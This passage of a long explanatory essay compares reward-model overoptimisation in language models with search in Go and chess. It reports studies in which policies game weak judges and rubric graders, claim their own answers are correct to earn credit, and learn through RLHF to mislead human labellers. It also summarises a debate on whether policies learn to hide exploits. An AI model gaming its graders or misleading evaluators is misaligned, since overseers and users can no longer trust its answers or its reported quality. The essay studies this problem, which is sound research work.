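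They tested this on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each, using a gold reward model and proxies of only 44 million parameters. Where the gold reward peaked and then fell, a well-chosen n or λ kept it at its peak. Where the proxy conflicted with the gold model from the start, the best setting was no selection. In a simulation that reversed the proxy's ranking of the top 5% of answers to a single prompt, tuned soft best-of-n got roughly 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n from about 50 samples on.

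HedgeTune needs gold scores for a sample of answers, which a developer using a reward model usually lacks. The developer may still be able to get a small labelled sample, though. Gui and colleagues used half of their labelled answers to set a limit on n and the other half to check it. In the six faulty combinations, the limit raised accuracy by an average of 9 points compared with always taking the best of 32.

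Theory also supports limiting n rather than using more complicated rules, at least when the goal is a high win rate, meaning the share of comparisons in which the selected answer beats an ordinary one. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) shows that if the reward model ranks typical pairs well, best-of-n with a well-chosen n does about as well as any method can. It can still overoptimise if n is too large, but the paper gives a variant that provably doesn't get worse as n grows.

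Yu and colleagues' method, which they call caution, needs no gold labels to detect suspicious answers. It is a form of pessimism, which means marking down options whose value is uncertain. A small network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the policy. It makes larger errors on unusual answers, and the method subtracts this error, multiplied by a weight, from the reward model's score. The table gives accuracy in percent, first at the best n and then at n = 512:

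| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

Caution removes most of the decline on GSM8K, the benchmark the small network was trained on. On the two harder benchmarks, the penalty works better alone than combined with the reward model's score, so the improvement there comes from ignoring the score. Part of the gain may also come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer in the wrong format first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

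A penalty on unusual answers also lowers the scores of excellent answers that are unlike what the policy usually writes, and these benchmarks hardly test for this effect. Search in Go is valuable partly because it finds strong moves to which the policy network gave a low probability.

### Language models as judges and graders

Developers now often replace the trained reward model with a general language model that judges answers or grades them against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested such a judge on GSM8K without giving it the correct answers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote answers, judged them, and trained on its own verdicts. Zhou made it answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low enough to leave many wrong answers to exploit.

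Training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. In a control run, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's overestimate barely changed, which indicates that the overestimate grew in the first run because of the judge's reward rather than the training method.

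Judges that had no part in the training also accepted many of the wrong answers. A panel of three models from different companies accepted 44% of them before training and 55% afterwards, even though all three models had to approve. It worked much better to have the judge commit to its own solution before using the answer it was checking, which cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to about 1%. This only works when the judge can solve the problem itself.

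The judge's overestimate also can't be larger than the policy's error rate, because acceptance can't exceed 100%. When the policy could write out its reasoning and got about 84% of answers right, the overestimate was only 9 points.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares a weak rubric grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with each grader on medical and science questions. They counted a credit as wrong only if three frontier models all rejected it. The share of newly earned credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

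The two medical policies also diverged on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

A policy can also earn credit by asserting that its answer is correct. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy whose answers averaged 0.83 on the original rubric. When a language model regraded them with instructions to give no credit for such assertions alone, the average fell to 0.42.

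### When more search keeps helping

When a language model judge picks the best of several sampled answers, results sometimes keep improving up to the largest number of samples tested. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the judge's choice beat a single answer by 7.8 points with 4 samples and by 17.2 points with 40. The gain grew by an average of nearly 3 points with each doubling of the number of samples and showed no sign of a peak. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) reports that choosing among eight mathematical proofs by a tournament of pairwise comparisons improved accuracy by 17%, though on only 134 problems.

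The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is the accuracy of the evaluator. Mahmoud and colleagues changed only the grader, keeping the policy and training settings the same, and found that whether the HealthBench score eventually fell depended on the grader. But overall accuracy is an incomplete guide, because selection depends on the answers competing for the top place on a particular prompt.

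*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four answers worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that gives all four the same top score can only pick at random, for an average of 0.74, even if its scores track quality well across different prompts. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of AI research agents did worse at picking the right candidate from a group than at comparing two. Some of that drop is expected, because picking from a group takes several correct comparisons. A judge that is right on 90% of pairs would prefer the right candidate to each of five rivals only 59% of the time if its errors were independent.

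The successes also come from small searches, which may have ended before any decline began. With the invented coefficients above, the gold reward rises until n = 147, so a test that ended at 40 samples would show only improvement.

The contrast with games depends on how much search is run. Selecting among a few dozen samples with a good reward model usually helps, much as a little search helps KataGo. At 512 samples, the reward model in Yu and colleagues' GSM8K test was nearly 8 points below its peak, while KataGo is still getting stronger at 512 visits. Nobody can tell from the proxy reward alone where the decline begins, because the proxy reward keeps rising.

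### When the gold standard is also a model

A gold model makes these experiments practical, but its scores can understate or overstate the harm. If the gold model and the proxy share a mistake, exploiting it raises both scores and the experiment doesn't detect the harm. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to people. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* used GPT-OSS-20B as one of its judges and GPT-OSS-120B, from the same family, as the final grader, so part of the measured improvement could be a shared preference. The gold model may also misjudge unusual answers, in which case a fall in its score may overstate the harm.

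*Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a constant bias in the gold judge, such as general strictness, can't explain a gold score that falls while the proxy score rises, because it would shift the whole curve equally. A bias that depends on the answer could still explain it. If the gold judge unfairly marks down long answers, for instance, the gold score will fall as training makes the answers longer.

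In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, whether training improved the model depended on how judges compared the answers. Even with the stronger grader, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges giving an overall verdict without it preferred the original model. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Sriraman and Block question whether a true numerical reward exists at all if people only ever compare answers.

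Yu, Gui and their colleagues found overoptimisation when they used correct answers as the standard, so it isn't just an artefact of gold models. In the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, human ratings also rose and then fell as the policy optimised its reward model harder. But correctness is easy to check mainly in mathematics, programming and similar tasks. For advice, essays and most other uses of a chatbot, estimates of how much quality is lost after a given amount of search still come mostly from other models.

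## Exact rules, opposing moves and final results

A Go program can correct its value network's mistake about a move as it searches, but best-of-n has no step that could correct a reward model's score. This may be why KataGo keeps getting stronger at amounts of search that make a language model's answers worse. Three features of games make the correction possible: exact rules, opposing moves and final results.

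First, game search uses exact rules. When AlphaZero considers a move, a simulator applies the rules and returns the resulting position. The value network may misjudge that position, but the position could occur in a real game. A program that had to guess the results of its moves could base its choice on positions that would never arise.

The second feature is opposing moves. At every other level of the tree, the search looks for the reply that is worst for the program. A plan that works only if the opponent overlooks something loses its high score once the search tries the right reply.

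Third, when a line of play reaches the end of the game, AlphaZero uses the final result under the rules instead of the network's estimate.

Exact rules, opposing moves and final results can correct the value network because its output is a prediction. A value of 0.6 estimates how the game will end, and searching deeper or playing the game out can show that the estimate was too high. With a reward model, the score is itself the objective, so if the model gives a bad answer 0.6, no later step in the search will change that score.

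In one sense a reward model also makes predictions, since developers train it to predict which answer people would prefer. They could check these predictions by showing people the answers that search selects. But neither best-of-n nor reinforcement learning against a frozen reward model includes such a check.

### A small tree, and the same scores in best-of-n

Suppose a program has to choose between moves A and B. Its value network rates the position after A at 0.6 and the position after B at 0.2. The value for B is correct. The value for A is badly wrong, because the opponent has a reply, A1, that wins the game on the spot. The policy network expects a harmless reply, A2, so the search tries that one first:

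| Pass down A | Position reached | Value returned | Mean value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | after A | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 2 | after A and A2 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 3 | after A and A1 | −1 | 0.07 |
| 4 | after A and A1 | −1 | −0.20 |

After one pass down each move, the program rates A highest. After the third pass down A, A's mean is below 0.2 and the program rates B highest. Any further passes down A mostly go to A1, because it is the opponent's best reply, and A's mean keeps falling towards −1. Minimax would give A a value of −1 as soon as it evaluated A1.

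In most real positions, the refuting reply doesn't end the game, so the correction depends on the network judging the position after A1 more accurately than it judged the position after A. It often does, because a threat is easier to recognise once the opponent has carried it out.

Now let A and B be two answers to a prompt, and suppose a reward model gives them the same scores as before, 0.6 for A and less for B. Best-of-2 picks A, although the correct scores are −1 for A and 0.2 for B. Neither drawing another 98 answers nor scoring A again changes A's score. A can lose only to an answer that scores higher, which may be better or even more overrated.

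The tree can also go wrong. Suppose that A still loses, but only nine moves later, and that the network rates every position before that at 0.6. With ten legal moves in each position, there are a billion ways to play those nine moves. Every pass down A returns 0.6 until one finds the loss. Until then, the mean is the same after 10,000 passes as after ten, and more search only adds visits to A, so the program plays it. KataGo makes this kind of mistake when it fails to recognize that its ring-shaped groups can be captured.

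The altered tree has both exact rules and opposing moves, but they don't help. Trying the opponent's best reply doesn't correct the network's error if the network also misjudges the resulting position. Search's only advantage over best-of-n here is that the loss is somewhere in the tree, so a large enough search would eventually reach it.

### AlphaGo trained on human preferences

In *RLHF is just barely RL*, Karpathy (2024) imagines training AlphaGo the way developers train chatbots. People look at pairs of Go positions and say which they prefer. The developer trains a reward model on about 100,000 of these comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning to find moves that lead to positions with high scores.

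Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, gives two reasons why this would fail. People's impressions of a position are a poor guide to who is winning. Much worse, in his view, training would quickly find positions that are unlike any in the comparisons but happen to get a very high score from the reward model. Winning at Go, by contrast, is a reward that he says takes little computation to evaluate and is impossible to game.

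His example changes both where the evaluator comes from and what the program uses it for. A program that made just the first change would use the same reward model, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, only in place of AlphaGo's value network. Its search would still take real results from finished games, and the program would still try to win. It would probably play much worse than AlphaGo, but deeper search could still refute its mistakes. Deep Blue's hand-tuned evaluation shows that an evaluator based on human judgement can support strong play. In Karpathy's example, making the score the goal does more damage than changing where the evaluator comes from.

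In a second thought experiment, only the final scoring depends on a learned judge. The rules for moving stay exact, the opponent still replies, and the program still learns from self-play. This is close to how people play. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, a 2026 interview with a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, explains that human players end a game by agreeing on which stones are dead, and play on if they disagree. Go programs use stricter rules that a computer can apply without judgement.

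Suppose the learned judge is right about 99.9% of finished games but wrongly gives Black the territory around one unusual pattern of stones. Searches that reach the end of a game return the judge's verdict, so Black steers towards the pattern and White tries to prevent it. The value network learns to predict the verdicts, perhaps perfectly. The program becomes very strong at a game slightly different from Go, and more search makes it stronger at that game. How much worse it plays real Go depends on how often one side can force the pattern.

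In this example, White's resistance limits the damage. No opponent resists a language model as it moves towards a flaw in its reward model. Even in the game, though, neither player has any reason to correct the judge, so perfect play by both sides would leave the judge's error in place.

MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, shows that the search doesn't need access to real results. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), MuZero always uses its network's value inside the tree, even for positions where the game is over, and the search can continue past the end of the game. But MuZero trains on real games, and its network learns to predict their results under the rules. In the second thought experiment, the judge's verdict replaces those results in training as well.

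### What AlphaZero's search converges to

Gwern Branwen argues that AlphaZero optimises its true reward, which is winning. As the tree grows, more of its lines end in finished games, and errors in the value network have less effect on the choice of move. In the limit, the search covers the whole game and picks the best move. Gwern therefore regards the network as only a cache, a stored approximation of what a much larger search would find. He points to Go programs that give up territory when they are ahead to make the win safer. They do this because their search counts only wins and losses, not the margin of victory.

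Alex Turner argues that training an evaluator on a reward and then searching with it doesn't mean the whole system optimises that reward. The evaluator might have learned to value something that correlated with winning in its training games, such as capturing pieces. He accepts that a system would optimise its reward if most of its strength came from searching directly on that reward, but he denies that AlphaZero works this way.

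The two therefore agree about unlimited search but disagree about the search that AlphaZero actually runs. The theory supports Gwern when search is unlimited. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) cites a 2006 proof that UCT, the most popular form of MCTS, finds the best move if it runs for long enough. It also cites a later proof that, in the worst case, the time UCT needs to do so grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree.

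No computer could examine every line of play in Go, which Jang roughly counts as 361 to the power of 300, or about 10^767. For most of the game, the program chooses moves using the network's estimates at positions far from the end. Gwern's description fits the last stage of a game much better, because the search reaches final results there. The fact that some programs give up territory doesn't prove the description right, since a network trained only on wins and losses could learn to do the same without any search.

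Even with unlimited search, the argument gives no reason to trust a reward model. A search converges to the best result according to whatever scores the ends of its tree. When a language model writes an answer, the end of the tree is the finished answer, which the reward model scores. A perfect search would return the answer with the highest reward model score, even if that score is wrong.

### Search without exact rules

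MuZero can also be used to test how much exact rules matter, because it searches without a simulator. Instead, a second network, the dynamics network, predicts what each move leads to. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on the board games 9x9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row) and on three Atari games. They also trained a decoder to turn the network's internal state back into a picture of the board or screen. The pictures became less accurate the further ahead the network predicted, and deteriorated more in the Atari games than in the board games.

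Guei and colleagues then varied the number of simulations, or passes, that the search makes before each move. Play in Go and Gomoku kept improving with larger searches. In Pong, the score stayed the same because the program already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, the score fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. The researchers suggest that errors in the predicted states built up and eventually harmed the search.

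In Go, the network's values for predicted positions were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so averaging over many positions removed much of the error. In Pong, the errors were mostly in the same direction, so averaging made little difference. Search can therefore help without exact rules, as long as the learned rules are accurate enough and their errors aren't all in the same direction.

The comparison doesn't isolate a single cause, however. Breakout and Ms. Pacman also lack an opponent who searches for a refutation, and Guei and colleagues trained their Atari models with only 18 simulations per move. Some of the decline may come from running the networks with a much larger search than they were trained with.

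Some games have exact rules that a program can't fully use. *Teamwork under extreme uncertainty* (2022) describes a program for competitive Pokémon battles. For each turn it looks ahead, the program has to guess the opponent's decision, the hidden properties of the opponent's Pokémon and the outcome of random events. Its designers concluded that looking too many turns ahead leads to worse decisions, because each guess rests on the previous ones, so they had to look for a depth that gave some foresight without too many guesses.

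### Games in which looking further ahead makes play worse

Deeper search can lead to worse moves even in a game with an opponent, exact rules and exactly known final results. Researchers discovered this around 1980 and called it look-ahead pathology. The best-known example is a game that the computer scientist Judea Pearl invented to study search algorithms.

Pearl's game is played on a board whose squares each have a random value of 1 or 0. One player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half, then the other does the same horizontally, and they alternate until one square is left. If it is a 1, the player who moved last wins. A natural evaluator is the number of 1s left on the board, since more 1s make that player more likely to win.

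Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, calculated how often minimax with this evaluator picks the right move when one of two moves wins and the other loses. The results for a position with 15 moves to go were:

| Moves searched ahead | Chance of picking the winning move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58.8% |
| 5 | 56.3% |
| 9 | 54.6% |
| 13 | 50.1% |
| 14 | 100% |

A search that looks 13 moves ahead chooses no better than chance. At 14 moves, it gets close enough to the end of the game for the count of 1s to determine the result, and it always chooses correctly. Final results help only once the search reaches them, and until then searching deeper mostly makes its choices worse.

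This happens even when the evaluator is more accurate near the end of the game. In Pearl's game, the count of 1s becomes much more reliable as the board shrinks. With three moves to go, a player who looks one move ahead chooses correctly 94.7% of the time. Deeper searches therefore use better estimates, but each level of minimax takes the highest or lowest of several estimates and so tends to select ones that are too high or too low. In the middle of the game, the harm from this selection outweighs the benefit of the better estimates.

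Nau then changed only how the board was set up, so that positions reached by similar moves tended to have similar values. The pathology disappeared, and with 14 moves to go, the chance of choosing correctly rose from 87.7% when looking one move ahead to 98.1% when looking 12 ahead. He suggested that chess and checkers resemble this second game, because a strong position usually leads to other strong positions.

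Early wins can also remove the pathology. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* (Abramson, 1985) attributes it to every win in such games lying at the same depth. In a related paper, *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, Abramson ran one program with two evaluators. Deeper search hurt performance when the evaluator recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognised them at various levels. This supports the idea that final results protect the search in chess, where checkmate can occur at many depths. Go games usually run much longer before the rules settle the result, so Go programs get less of this protection in the opening.

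The averaging in MCTS also has a problem. Nguyen and Ramanujan designed games in which every position is a win or a loss, and a parameter called the critical rate controls how easily a player can lose a winning position. At a critical rate of 1, exactly one move from a winning position keeps the win, while at 0 every move does.

Averaging can fail in a game with a critical rate of 1 and two moves per position. The position after the right move is a win and the position after the wrong move is a loss. One level further down, all the positions that follow the right move are wins, but so are half of those that follow the wrong one. The gap in the share of wins halves with each level, and ten levels down it is about 0.1 percentage points. If a search spreads its visits evenly, then as it grows it averages over more and more positions from levels where the two moves have nearly the same share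 of wins. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that in such games a search forced to explore widely enough gets worse as it grows, even if its evaluator is perfect.

They ran UCT for between 10 and 100,000 passes on 500 games per setting. At a critical rate of 1, larger searches ended up worse in every setting. At 0.9, whether this happened depended mainly on the number of moves per position and how widely the search explored. At 0.5, there was almost no pathology. They also used Stockfish, a leading chess program, to estimate critical rates in real chess, and found that 40 to 50% of sampled positions had a rate above 0.9.

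Nguyen and Ramanujan showed the effect only in invented games and left open whether it occurs in real ones. They cite a 2010 analysis which found that minimax pathology is not widespread in real games, although it occurs in some parts of chess and some versions of the board game kalah. In real chess, the rate changes during a game, and AlphaZero's policy network limits the dilution by concentrating the search on a few plausible moves. AlphaZero therefore doesn't necessarily play half of its chess positions worse when it searches more.

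Pathology can also occur in search without an opponent. *Thinking Too Much* examined programs that look for a path across a map and found some degree of pathology in over 90% of the problems. Exact rules and depth are therefore not enough to make search helpful, which also depends on how the evaluator's errors are spread over the tree and how soon final results appear.

### Chess and Go programs against perfect play

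Endgames with known solutions show how often search corrects the evaluator in real games. Databases called tablebases give the correct result of every chess position with up to seven pieces. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) checked Leela Chess Zero's moves against these tablebases. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

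Leela's strongest network made about 47,600 mistakes without search across about 20.6 million positions from six kinds of four-piece endgame. With 400 simulations per move it made 714, a reduction of more than 98%. Haque, Husna and colleagues report in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that even a small search removed every mistake in positions where the deciding mate was less than 35 moves away, counting both players' moves.

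The improvement from search doesn't depend on averaging. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) also tested Stockfish, which uses an efficient form of minimax. On the four sets of positions they tested with search, looking at up to 400 positions per move made both Stockfish and Leela much more accurate.

Some of the remaining mistakes follow the pattern of the small tree. In one position, a pawn move wins and a king move only draws, but Leela's value network rates the position after the king move slightly higher. At around 2,200 simulations, the search gets deep enough to confirm the win, and the pawn move's value jumps. Leela plays the pawn move from 2,700 simulations on. In another position, Leela needs about 12,000 simulations to give up a king move that only draws. Deep search eventually corrected the mistakes that Haque and colleagues examined in detail.

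Go is harder to check because the board fills up during the game and endgames don't get simpler in the same way. In *Analysing KATAGO*, Husna and Müller (2025) used endgame puzzles in which safe stones divide the board into independent regions. An exact solver can work out each region separately and combine the results mathematically, without any learned judgement. With perfect play, White can win each of the original 22 puzzles by half a point.

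KataGo's strong network found a correct move in 58% of these puzzles without search and in 74% with 100 visits. But when Husna and Müller kept doubling the number of visits, up to 102,400, its success rate across their puzzles rose at first and then began to fall. There were so few difficult puzzles that a handful of changed answers could have caused the decline, and a weaker network kept improving. In easier positions that it should have won, KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of its games against the solver.

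In one puzzle, KataGo finds a winning move after about 1,600 visits, then abandons it for a losing one as the search continues. In another, only one move wins, and KataGo never chooses it, even with 200,000 visits. It estimates its chance of winning at 30 to 34%, although the true figure is 100%, and after 25,600 visits nearly all of the search goes to a single losing move. This is an example of the altered tree, in which the network misjudges too many reachable positions for the search to detect the error.

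Husna and Müller trace many of the errors to long corridors on the board, where several moves have similar values. KataGo often chooses a simple capture worth slightly less than the best move, because its network has not learned the relative values of such moves. The network would need to learn them from positions in which the difference decides the game.

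## Corrective data from self-play and from human labels

A network learns to judge a type of position from games in which such positions affected the result. Self-play produces many of these games automatically, because the program's search keeps choosing moves that lead to positions its value network overrates.

Suppose the value network rates the position after some move at 0.6, although the opponent has a winning reply. Because of this high value, the search selects the move in a training game. The opponent, another copy of the same program, finds the reply and wins. The program stores the position with the result −1, and the next update lowers the network's value for this position and similar ones. This correction takes only computing time, and no person has to notice the mistake.

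Self-play is slower to correct the network when it underrates a move, because the search avoids the move and no game shows that it was good. During training, AlphaZero therefore adds random noise to the policy's probabilities for the next move, so that the search tries some moves it would otherwise neglect.

With a reward model, such corrections have to come from people. They judge the outputs that search selects, and the developer can then retrain the reward model on their judgements.

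### How many labels, and on which outputs

AlphaZero's training for Go used 21 million games. At roughly 200 moves a game, that is about 4 billion positions labeled with a result, although positions from the same game share one result. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward models for summaries on about 65,000 human comparisons, and the largest dataset in Aouad and colleagues' simulations had 300,000. If a person needed one minute per comparison, 21 million comparisons would take 350,000 hours, or about 175 years of full-time work.

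A careful choice of outputs to label can make up for part of this difference. Suppose a reward model badly overrates 1 answer in 1,000, giving it a higher score than any ordinary answer. Among 1,000 randomly chosen answers, people would find about one of these on average, and more than a third of the time they would find none. Best-of-1,000 picks an overrated answer whenever its sample contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If people instead label the answers that best-of-n selects for 1,000 different prompts, they see far more of the overrated ones:

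| Samples n | Chance that best-of-n picks an overrated answer | Overrated answers among 1,000 selected ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 16 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 632 |

In best-of-1,000 sampling, a label on a selected answer is over 600 times as likely to expose the error as a label on a random one. If the reward model learned from these labels to recognise nine in ten of the overrated answers, best-of-1,000 would then pick an overrated answer less than 10% of the time.

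A developer who checks only random answers may not notice the problem, since the reward model is right about 99.9% of them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites a similar theoretical result, that a reward model with a small error on its training data can still lead to a policy far worse than the best one if the policy's outputs differ from that data.

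Some developers therefore collect labels in repeated rounds. In each round, the developer trains a reward model on human comparisons, optimises the policy against it, and asks people to compare new pairs of answers from the optimised policy. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes this process and reports that Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama models went through such rounds. It also criticises the usual choice of pairs as inefficient, because developers take whatever pairs the policy produces.

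### The exchange between Ryan Greenblatt and Adam Gleave

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, warns that a system in training may exploit its reward model faster than people can correct it, or learn to trick them. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and FAR.AI's Adam Gleave debated how much this matters.

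Greenblatt expects fresh human labels to fix each exploit. When the policy learns to exploit an error in the reward model, the answers that exploit it appear in the next batch that people compare. People mark them down, and the retrained reward model stops rewarding them. The policy may then find another error, which the next batch fixes. On this view, an easily exploited reward model only lowers sample efficiency, meaning the developer needs more labels for the same result.

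He doesn't expect the reward model ever to become robust to all possible answers, and he thinks it doesn't need to. It only has to be roughly right about the answers the current policy writes, and each batch of labels lets the developer optimise a little further before collecting the next. Greenblatt also thought sample efficiency was already good enough, since preference training was a commercial success, and that it was improving as models grew. A policy doesn't need to be clever to exploit a reward model, so he expected these failures to appear early and companies to have strong commercial reasons to fix them.

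Gleave agrees with much of this. He accepts that where people can judge the answers, the problem is sample efficiency. At worst, the policy moves from one exploit to the next and never becomes useful, which he considers probably not very dangerous. But he thinks the number of labels needed could be enormous. It might grow only linearly if the reward model generalises well from each correction, but exponentially if people have to correct most exploits individually.

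The number of human labels needed to correct a reward model depends on how far each correction generalizes. Suppose a reward model overrates certain combinations of 20 stylistic features, each of which an answer either has or lacks. There are 2^20 combinations, or about a million. If each label corrects only the combination it was given for, people may need hundreds of thousands of labels. If the reward model can learn the effect of each feature separately, a few dozen might be enough. Adding ten more features would multiply the number of labels needed by about 1,000 in the first case and about 1.5 in the second.

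Gleave points out that in the exponential case, a developer might as well drop the reward model and have people score the policy's answers directly. He adds that in other areas, deliberately training models on attacks has made them more robust but still left them vulnerable. He sees no reason why preference training should do better when it includes attacks only as a side effect.

The two also disagree about what future training will require. Gleave suspects that preference training needs few labels because it mostly brings out abilities the language model already has. Teaching a model to do a task much better than any person would take far more training, and he doubts that people could label fast enough to keep up with the exploits. Greenblatt isn't convinced that so much training will be necessary. Predicting human writing very well may already require more ability than the writers had,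 so bringing out existing abilities could be enough.

Gleave's reply is strongest when an answer is too complex for people to check, because they then can't supply the correction that Greenblatt's argument relies on. Developers hope to handle such cases with scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge difficult work, but a policy could also exploit these systems' errors.

Greenblatt thinks an argument similar to his also applies to scalable oversight, and Gleave suggests how it might work. Oversight methods already have to handle a person who often answers "I don't know". A model that imitates the person could give the same answer when it encounters an exploit, which would trigger closer examination of the case. Gleave still thinks reliably detecting exploits is hard, though perhaps easier than making a model fully robust.

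Their last disagreement is about what the policy learns while the reward model is still wrong. Greenblatt expects occasional rewards for exploits to do little lasting harm. Gleave worries most about this harm, because correcting the reward model later might either remove the unwanted behaviour or teach the policy to hide it better.

As a precaution, Gleave proposes that after people have labelled the optimised policy's answers, the developer should go back to the policy from before that round and train it again with the corrected reward model. The policy the developer keeps has then never received a reward for the exploit. He expects this to need many more labels, and suggests using the extra cost to measure how serious the lack of robustness is.

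### Experiments with repeated rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of preference training on a policy with 410 million parameters. A gold model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human labellers and compared answers to 1,000 instructions in each round. The proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million parameters.

In the first round, the gold reward collapsed and became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and every method still overoptimised slightly after the fourth.

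Some of the improvement came from having more data, since reward models trained on the labels from all rounds did best. But a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round model, which was trained on just as many. Unlike the first-round labels, its labels were for answers from an optimised policy. This supports Greenblatt's view that fresh labels on the policy's own outputs are especially useful, although Wolf and colleagues repeated the version with only the latest labels just four times.

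The starting policy for each round also mattered. The most reliable option was to retrain the original policy with the new reward model, which is close to Gleave's precaution. When training instead continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model kept receiving new labels. A compromise that blended the weights of earlier policies improved steadily but couldn't fix the worst runs.

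Gleave was therefore right that damage from one round can persist after people have corrected the reward model, but the cause in this experiment seems more ordinary than the one he worries about. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's answers after heavy optimisation, which left later training with few distinct answers to reinforce.

Retraining a reward model on a policy's outputs can preserve or worsen the errors that the policy exploits. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) call this alignment collapse in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*.

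In one of their simulations, the policy chose points in a ten-dimensional space where the true reward had a single narrow peak. The reward model was a small neural network retrained on the 50 most recent points, each labelled with its exact true reward. The policy first moved towards the peak and then drifted away from it, which wrong labels can't explain because the labels were exact. Collapse was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward, and a larger reward model could make ordinary repeated training work much better. The 50-point limit may also have contributed, since it removed older corrections from the training data.

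Their remedy is to mark down an answer in advance if training on it would lower its score. For a reward model trained on squared error, the adjustment is

−(r − U)·‖∇r‖²

Here r is the reward model's score, U is the true reward, and ‖∇r‖² measures how strongly training on the answer would change its score. If r = 5, U = 2 and ‖∇r‖² = 0.5, the adjustment is −1.5, which lowers the score to 3.5 at a weight of 1. Developers don't know U, so Gauthier and colleagues also tested an adjustment that estimates the error from how scores changed between the last two versions of the reward model.

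They compared both versions with ordinary repeated training on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with another language model providing the preferences. On 817 test questions, the version that used the true preferences won 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The version that estimated them won 55%, but 374 of its comparisons were ties. The first version also consulted the source of the preferences while choosing among answers, so part of its advantage comes from information that a developer wouldn't normally have.

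### Labellers that can be misled

Fresh labels correct an exploit only if the labeller recognises it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct. Preference training didn't make the model better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which people accepted its wrong answers by 24.1% on a question-answering task and 18.3% on a programming task. The researchers used a standard training method and weren't trying to produce a misleading model. Labellers with more time or better tools might have caught more of the errors.

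More labels won't help if people consistently prefer the exploit. For example, if people choose a persuasive wrong answer over a plain correct one 60% of the time, a Bradley-Terry reward model with enough data learns to score the wrong answer log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above the correct one. Further labels only make that estimate more precise. Labelling the outputs that search favours then helps less, because those outputs are the most likely to have fooled the labeller. A Go program's training data doesn't have this weakness, because the rules determine whether a group is captured, however safe it looked.

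Developers can save human effort by having a model provide the labels, but these will then contain the model's errors. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes repeated training in which a pretrained reward model labels the new pairs. If that reward model overrates a type of answer, it will also overrate it when labeling the new pairs.

A model that labels its own work may also confirm its own mistakes. The model in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* accepted most of its own wrong answers. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems to him very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. He doesn't establish whether training against AI graders caused this.

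### Retraining KataGo against its attackers

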